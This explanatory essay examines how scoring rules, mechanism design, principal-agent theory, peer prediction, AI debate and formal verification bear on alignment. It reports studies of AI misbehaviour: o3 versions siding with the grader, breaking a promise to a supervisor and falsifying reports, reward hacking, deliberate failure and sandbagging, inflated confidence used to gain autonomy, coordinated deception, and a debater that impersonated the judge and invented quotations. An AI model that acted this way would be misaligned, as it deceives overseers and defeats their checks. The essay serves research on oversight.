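Scoring rules apply the same thinking to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is $p$ but reports $q$. Under the Brier score, which dates from 1950, the forecaster's payment is $-(q-a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The expected payment is

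$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the one before it is highest when $q = p$. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% expects −0.21 for saying so, −0.25 for saying 90% and −0.30 for saying 100%. Economists and statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honesty gives the best expected score. Some rules that look sensible aren't proper. If the payment were $q$ when it rained and $1-q$ when it didn't, the same forecaster would expect 0.58 for an honest report and 0.70 for claiming to be certain. The penalty $-\log p$ that developers use in pretraining is proper.

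### A reward is not a wage

These results assume that the agent has stable preferences and values the payments. They also assume that the designer can describe at least the range of preferences the agent might have, and can commit to the rules.

A developer can easily commit to a reward during training, because the code calculates exactly the reward that the developer specified. Committing to an offer after training is harder. Researchers often test models by telling them things that aren't true, so a model that could evaluate an offer from its developer would have some grounds for doubting it.

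It is less clear what an AI system's preferences are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that a human agent arrives with their own interests, whereas the designer chooses an AI system's goal. A conflict of interest arises only because the reward the designer wrote down differs from what the designer wanted. Bergemann and colleagues add that training gives modern models preferences nobody fully knows. They suggest treating "preferences" as shorthand for coherent choices and including the designer's uncertainty about them in the mathematics. This approach requires models to choose consistently. Bergemann and colleagues predict that commercial pressure will make future models more consistent.

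Payments are the part of mechanism design that fits AI models worst. A model can't keep or spend a reward, which training uses only to adjust the model's weights. An employee who gets a bonus for honesty is still the same person afterward and would like another, but rewarding a model for an honest answer changes the model slightly, making it more likely to give such answers whether or not it wants anything.

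One advantage of this difference is that a developer can read a theorem about which report earns the most as a theorem about which behaviour training will tend to strengthen, without assuming that the model has preferences. But then the developer can't use the theorem to predict how the model will behave when nobody is scoring it. Training might have produced a model that is honest out of habit, or one that tries to get high scores and is honest when honesty scores well.

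### Do models side with their grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves just like one that is trying to do what they intended. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

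They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code, for example single quotation marks, and users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy used single quotation marks, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader prefers single}) - R(\text{grader prefers double})$$

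A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader against users. The documents need to give the parties conflicting tastes, because in early experiments whose documents described only one party's taste, models inferred that the others shared it.

The researchers tested the method on three model organisms, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

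They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those others, the gap changed much less across versions.

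The most striking experiment concerned honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other set they swapped roles. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed for its task. It broke the promise this often:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
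|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern. Training a model to cheat also increased the effect. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap in code style averaged 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. The average rose to 86 points after another group trained the model to exploit flaws in its tests. For the open model Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points.

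These results call for caution because all of the tasks involved code or something close to it, the o3 versions had not been through safety training, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, though the researchers checked this and several other explanations, and none accounted for the results. Their definition also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that pleases its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

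Still, the late version of o3 behaved rather like the agent in an economics textbook, because its behaviour changed greatly with what it believed would be rewarded. That makes the theorems more relevant, but it is also evidence against the model being simply honest. An incentive works only while the agent expects someone to apply it, and most of a model's use comes after training has ended. Further training may not help much either, since it has nothing to correct when a model correctly guesses what the grader will reward.

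### Contracts with gaps

Somebody has to specify the right incentives, even for an agent that responds to them perfectly. The economist's ideal is a complete contingent contract, which states the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why real contracts fall short. A seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Similarly, OpenAI once rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the same targets without finishing the race.

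Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched economists' reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in reward functions. Nobody can think of every situation, and covering more of them takes time and money. Courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't verify, and similarly, developers can't use a reward that no known method can teach. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to renegotiate, as developers do when they expect to revise a reward later. They concluded that badly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should design for them.

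"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" drew its main proposal more from legal scholarship than from incentive theory. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, no court would make a buyer pay for rotten peas, even if the contract didn't mention their condition. The paper therefore proposed that researchers build AI that fills gaps as people do. Language models have since learned many such conventions from ordinary text, apparently without help from contract theory.

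The economic vocabulary has continued to spread. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes an action and its reward as a contract between developer and model, and says that a model "rejects" the contract if it fails to converge on the desired output. A worker who rejects a contract has considered the terms and decided against them. A model usually hasn't done anything like this when training fails, and calling the failure rejection doesn't help anyone predict or fix it.

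A debate in 2020 tested whether economists' principal-agent models could settle a disagreement about AI risk. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that one of Paul Christiano's accounts of how AI could go badly wrong implied enormous agency rents, the gains an agent can extract because the principal can't monitor it perfectly or easily replace it. Hanson thought the economic literature gave little reason to expect rents that large. The essay *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* replied that Christiano's account didn't require them, because AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and only later use the accumulated influence against people's interests. Principal-agent models cover how much an agent can extract, but not how it uses those gains.

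The essay also considered an AI system that causes a catastrophe its designers never imagined. Most principal-agent models exclude this case because they assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. According to the essay, the economist Daniel Garrett said that one can easily write a model without that assumption. For example, a principal might reward an agent for lowering carbon dioxide levels, unaware that some chemical reaction would lower them by killing everyone. The principal would then be rewarding the agent for causing that reaction. This conclusion follows so directly that economists have had little reason to study the case. The essay adds that the models usually assume enforceable contracts, and that an extensive search found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

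Hanson objected that he had only put the burden of argument on people who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. Another reply dismissed complaints about brittle models and unrealistic assumptions because people can make them against any theory. One commenter thought the essay was wrong to worry about enforcement, because if the "contract" is a metaphor for the motivation developers build into a system, the system enforces the contract by acting on that motivation. Another asked why there would be any rents if AI systems competed for work, and the authors withdrew a claim that agents would inevitably extract some.

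The complaint about brittleness is generic, but the point about unawareness is more specific, and the replies don't really answer it. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely designers are to overlook a dangerous action, and a model that assumes an answer can't provide evidence for it.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Scoring rules have had a more practical career. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence $q$ along with each answer, and added the Brier score to the reward:

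$$\text{reward} = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $q = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs were missing. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the difference between the confidence and the share of right answers. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions. One baseline was a second 7-billion-weight model, trained only to judge whether the answers of the model with the ordinary reward were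 right:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier score greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. It did only slightly better than the second model, but the second model doubles the expense. On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The theorem describes the best possible policy, but training isn't guaranteed to find that policy for questions unlike those used in training.

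Some ways of combining a scoring rule with a reward for correct answers encourage a model to fail on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score to improve calibration. An honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success now gets an average reward of $0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = -0.12$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. With this weighting, failing on purpose is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Adding a logarithmic score to the reward for correct answers has a similar flaw. The scoring rule is still proper in all these cases, because reporting honest confidence in a given answer maximizes the expected score. The problem arises because the model also chooses the answer, whereas a weather forecaster can't affect the weather.

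*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which rewards avoid this problem. It also reports that models trained on flawed rewards learned to fail some questions on purpose, while models trained on sound rewards resisted doing so. The old guarantee did not hold under the new conditions, so researchers proved a new one that does.

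### Scoring answers that nobody can check

The Brier score requires someone to know the right answer, but developers would most like a model to be honest about questions whose answers they don't know. Economists have a method for such questions called peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. It pays people according to how well their reports help to predict other people's reports. For example, if several diners independently review the same restaurant, one honest review should make the others easier to predict.

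Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, computes how probable one answer is before and after reading another. The score for answer $A_s$, judged by its help in predicting $A_t$, is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

The expert does not have to decide who is right. If reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is about −0.69.

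If all the models share prior beliefs about how answers are related, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, so no model gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues proved that something close to this still holds when beliefs differ, if the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough. Neither result rules out coordinated lying.

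To test peer prediction as a training method, researchers taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores, without any information about which answers were correct. Although the expert model had only 135 million weights, this training restored most of the accuracy the Llama model had lost. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-weight model to judge the answers directly.

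Other results were less consistent. In one comparison, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same 7-billion-weight model answered each question. A half-billion-weight expert gave the honest copy the higher score 80% of the time, but a 3-billion-weight expert from the same family did so only 44% of the time. Small experts generally did better. The researchers explain that an expert that can't work out the answer alone has to rely more on what it reads, so a misleading answer makes its predictions worse than it would a stronger expert's. When a fairly strong judge was available, asking it directly identified correct answers better than the scores did. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 across topics in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

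Coordinated deception is the biggest worry. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-weight expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert resisted deception better. Economists developed the theory for separate people, who have to communicate to collude. Copies of one language model might all give the same false answer without communicating, because they have the same weights.

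Using language models as judges adds another problem because what they read can sway them. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies AI agents that are paid for advice and argues that an adviser's report should influence the decision but never the answer used to determine its payment. Della Penna proves that a larger payment can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision but cannot offset its ability to influence the judge, because the rewards for manipulation and honesty increase by the same factor.

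### When a report has consequences

Developers would also like to use a model's stated confidence, for example to decide whether it may act without asking a person first. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, showed that this can undo the scoring rule. In their set-up, an agent that reports confidence $r$ in an action whose true chance of success is $p$ has the expected payoff

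$$-w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,q(r)\,R$$

The first part is the Brier score with weight $w_C$. In the second, $q(r)$ is the probability that a person approves the action, $R$ is the agent's reward for carrying it out, and $w_A$ is the weight on acting independently. Suppose people approve anything with a stated confidence of at least 80%, and the agent's true chance is 70%. Claiming 80% loses the agent $0.01\,w_C$ on the first part and gains $w_A R$ on the second, so with equal weights and a reward of 1, the gain is a hundred times the loss.

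A gentler rule doesn't solve the problem. If the probability of approval simply equals the stated confidence and $R$ is 1, the best report is

$$r = p + \frac{w_A}{2w_C}$$

With $w_A$ a fifth of $w_C$, the agent adds ten percentage points to every estimate, up to 100%. Lovén and colleagues proved more generally that an agent can't be fully helpful, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at once, though it can achieve any two exactly. The proof assumes that some tasks are beyond what the agent can do reliably, that the overseer enforces a real standard, and that the agent gains from approval. All the solutions they describe give up full autonomy. They also tested the idea by selecting the highest-scoring of several outputs from open models under 540 settings, and the results supported all five of their predictions. Selecting outputs is milder optimisation than training, but there is no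 obvious reason why training on the same payoff would produce more honest reports.

Economists already knew about the underlying problem. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that scoring rules no longer guarantee honest forecasts when someone bases a decision on them, and others later fixed this by requiring the decision-maker to choose partly at random. Lovén and colleagues cite this work and explain why the fix isn't available when the agent's stake comes from the action itself. The warnings about causal mediation, by contrast, reached AI without references to the original work.

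Bergemann and colleagues have gone furthest in adapting mechanism design itself to AI. They assume that the designer is uncertain about both what a model wants and what it can do, and that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one. Under these assumptions, a version of the revelation principle still holds. One of their examples is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to seem less capable. The designer wants the action $a$ to match some fact $\theta$ about the world, and values the result at $-(a-\theta)^2$. The model's own payoff is $-(a-\theta-b)^2$, so it prefers an action that differs from $\theta$ by its bias $b$. After the test, the designer decides which actions to permit.

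If more capable models are less biased, the designer can do as well as if they knew everything about the model. The designer would give capable models more freedom, so those models have a reason to show their ability on a test, and incapable models can't imitate them. If more capable models are more biased, the designer would want to restrict them, so they would deliberately perform like incapable models. The test then can't separate the two, and the designer can only offer every model the same permissions.

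Other examples give more hopeful results. A weak monitor can choose rewards that make a stronger model do exactly what people want, even if the designer doesn't know the monitor's bias. When several agents have different beliefs about one another, the designer can bring about any outcome by scoring their reports about each other. These results need strong assumptions. The monitor must be able to see the stronger model's bias, and the scoring scheme needs unlimited rewards that use up no resources. No employer could offer unlimited pay, but a developer can multiply a training reward by a million just by changing a number. The model may not respond to the larger number as the theory requires, though, because training algorithms often rescale rewards. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised and hope they will lead to empirical work.

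### Vocabulary and working tools

Alignment researchers have widely adopted terms from economics such as "principal" and "incentive", and the theory of incomplete contracts gave them an early reason to expect gaps in every reward function. But economics has not produced a training method that beats a baseline, and it couldn't settle the question people applied it to in the 2020 debate. Its best use so far may be to make assumptions explicit. The sandbagging result, for instance, shows why a developer should check whether capability and bias rise together before relying on a test.

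Scoring rules now work in practice. They produce better calibration than the ordinary reward, though their guarantee holds only for questions with known answers and a reward that researchers have checked for perverse incentives. Adoption is growing but started low. In 2025 Damani and colleagues wrote that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning still used right-or-wrong rewards. *ConfTuner* (2025) built a version of the Brier score into ordinary fine-tuning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports that TypeSafe trains its model Jev with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, whose details are not public. The paper also notes that when the right answer is known in advance, a developer can apply the scoring rule directly, without reinforcement learning. Peer prediction is at an earlier stage, with one promising training experiment and a known weakness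 to coordinated lies.

Scoring rules probably transferred most easily because they don't require a model to have goals of its own. Training can push any model towards the behaviour that scores best. The more ambitious mechanisms need an agent that pursues its own payoff, and the experiments on o3 suggest that reinforcement learning may be producing something like one. Few developers would welcome such a model, even if it suited these mechanisms better, because it would have no reason to be honest once it concluded that its answers weren't being scored.

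## Did interactive proofs from complexity theory make debate a way to reach the truth?

Peer prediction can fail when models agree on a lie. Debate gives two models a reason not to agree, because each can gain only what the other loses. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Part of that field covers how a weak checker can get reliable answers from a powerful but untrusted source.

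### Questioning a prover

An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful prover, who may lie, and a verifier with little computing power. The verifier should accept the prover's claim if it is true and reject it with high probability if it is false (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*).

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend says their colours differ. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend always knows if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. She can therefore check a claim about something she can't see.

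In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a fast verifier can check by questioning an all-powerful prover. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

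But the proof needs an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and nobody has one for whether a contract is fair. Complexity theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that if a conclusion depends on a thousand of the oracle's answers, and one wrong answer would reverse it, the verifier has to check all thousand.

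### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover to identify wrong answers for the verifier. Two models answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that models trained this way will also answer honestly outside a debate.

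To analyse the game, they replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$, which reads the question $q$ and the statements $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ and says yes or no. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. Alice can force a win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Alice can win if she has a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on until the judge says yes. A theorem shows that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The number of statements needed grows only modestly with the question's length. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result still holds when the judge can consult an oracle.

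They illustrate it by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, though there are really 18. In each round she must say how many lie in each half of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Lower half | Upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 | 8 | Upper |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Upper |
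| 48–63 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Upper |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Lower |
| 56–59 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Lower |
| 56–57 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Upper |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 57 is prime. The judge divides 57 by 3 and gets 19, so Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and one division, without counting any primes. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds would settle a dispute about all the numbers below $2^{100}$.

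But Bob had to know each time which half was wrong. For numbers up to $2^{100}$, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around $2^{50}$ steps, or a quadrillion. "Optimal play" means that both debaters always find their best statement, however much computation that requires. The theorem also assumes that the judge is never wrong about the last small question.

### Judges who misunderstand

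Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem is only an analogy for debates with human judges and ordinary language. They based their proposal on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where this holds. They also worried that judges might simply prefer the side they already believed. *Confirmation bias* says the ideal judge has neutral expectations and doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours, but real judges will often fall short of that. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even a protocol that produces the right verdict may not control what else the judge learns from the transcript.

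*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers dealt with ambiguity through cross-examination. They save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer.

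The researchers also needed a way to score the debaters' probabilities. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used a proper scoring rule, as economists would.

### Flaws that nobody can find

One remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

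Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it must be prime because it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims is false, but reliably identifying the false one would let an honest opponent factor the number. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater splits the disputed range again. The prime-counting debate worked because Bob could always locate the error.

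A judge could learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these were much harder to tell from honest ones. An honest argument may also be long, and its critic can also say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Almost any step the judge checks turns out to be right, whether the argument is honest or not.

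This undermines the theorem's promise for debaters with limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can then trust roughly those claims whose full argument the debater could have written out and had checked, a much smaller class than PSPACE.

### Two repairs to the theory

In doubly efficient debate, one debater writes out every step of an argument, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under appropriate assumptions, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. They also used a computer to check the proof of one of their main theorems.

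The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning was short. For instance, it might take thousands of pages to justify an expert's quick intuition to a beginner.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed Bob's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and bets that his probability is too high or too low.

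Suppose Alice's argument needs ten claims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true and that the overall conclusion is false. If Alice bets that one of his probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Alice gains nothing on average, so obfuscation no longer helps her. By the general theorem, Bob can always find probabilities that work nearly this well. He needs little more computation than Alice, but only if each claim splits into few parts, because the bound on his work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts, which is about a billion for ten parts.

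An honest Alice also has to be able to win, and here the theorem needs a condition called stability. If each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of changing, the conclusion must satisfy

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for a small number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn that majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its claims, $\rho$ is 10. The guaranteed reward for honesty is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for an argument $d$ levels deep. With five levels, that is about 1 in 4,000 for the drug example's $\rho$ and one in a million for the other, and a training algorithm would struggle to detect either difference. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with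 false ones. The first version of the theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who then joined the project found and corrected.

Chen and colleagues found a similar condition. They proved that a single prover is enough, without debate, when the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong. The verifier can then check a sample. They consider this condition more realistic than debate's assumptions that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful.

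### Debaters with information the judge lacks

In most early experiments, the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to a small neural network that acted as the judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar was counted as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits fooled the judge.

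Later experiments replaced images with long stories, of which the judge could read only quoted passages. The usual baseline was consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then showed that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate. However, NYU's Alignment Research Group had found in preliminary experiments that more skilled models also made judges more accurate in baselines without debate's distinctive features.

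The comparisons with consultancy deserve less weight for two reasons. First, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultant in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%. A real model would usually argue for the answer it thought was right. Second, a verified quotation can settle a question about a story without anyone reasoning well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage.

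### Debaters who only reason better

Hiding a text from the judge probably doesn't reproduce the advantage a future model will have over people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also tested debate on tasks without hidden information, such as mathematics and logic, and added a baseline in which the judge answered alone. On these tasks, debate didn't consistently beat that baseline.

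Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when it helps. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, commented on the solution. A weaker judge, who could see everything, then decided whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the first model defended its own solution and there was no critic. The score averages how well the judge does on right and on wrong solutions:

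| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique.

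Debate has been less helpful to human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about obscure technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

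Language models gave mixed results as judges in the same experiment. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. The theorem also relies on the dispute narrowing to something the judge can check. Nothing forced the debates to do this, because the debaters argued about facts that the judges had no way to look up.

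### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of these experiments only tested judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The baseline left out Bob.

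Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, as in reward overoptimisation. Asking the judge to compare two solutions, as labellers do, made this happen sooner. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the true answers, and it stayed near that peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

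The result depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also trained Bob to convince the judge of the truth, using the real answers, but he learned only slowly. None of this fits well with the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

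It is also unclear how much the contest itself contributes. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the most successful. Adding a critic often made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting for better critics brought no measurable further improvement. The experiment had only 28 questions in its main set, so it could have missed a small effect. By contrast, in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

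### A critic without the theorem

A simple form of debate has survived in practice, in which one model answers, another criticises, and a weaker judge decides. It does better than a judge without a critic on some checkable tasks, and it can delay the exploitation of a judge during training. But the experiments that worked use little of what complexity theory added to the much older practice of asking for a second opinion. An answer followed by one critique corresponds to only the first two steps of the formula. The theorem gets its power from many more steps, each narrowing the dispute.

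The original guarantee doesn't hold for debaters with limited computing power. The repaired versions are mathematically sound, but they still need a judge who answers the small questions correctly, and prover-estimator debate also needs arguments that don't depend on a single claim. Nobody has shown that real debates between language models meet these conditions. Kenton and colleagues call their work an early step and have yet to extend it to tasks without checkable answers, where developers would most need debate.

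The theory suggests what to test next. Researchers could give debaters long arguments with a planted flaw, some depending on every step and others on a majority of the evidence, and see whether judges do better on the second kind. If they don't, stability isn't the condition that matters in practice.

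## Did formal verification from software engineering prove AI systems safe?

Every version of debate needs a judge who answers the last small question correctly. In formal verification, the judge is a proof checker, a short program that checks a mathematical proof line by line. Software engineers use such proofs to show that a program behaves properly on every possible input, including inputs no tester would think to try.

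### A proof about a program

Verification begins with a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For a program that sorts lists, an engineer might require the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The engineer then needs a mathematical model of how the program works and a proof that this model satisfies the specification. A proof checker examines every step, so it doesn't matter who or what finds the proof.

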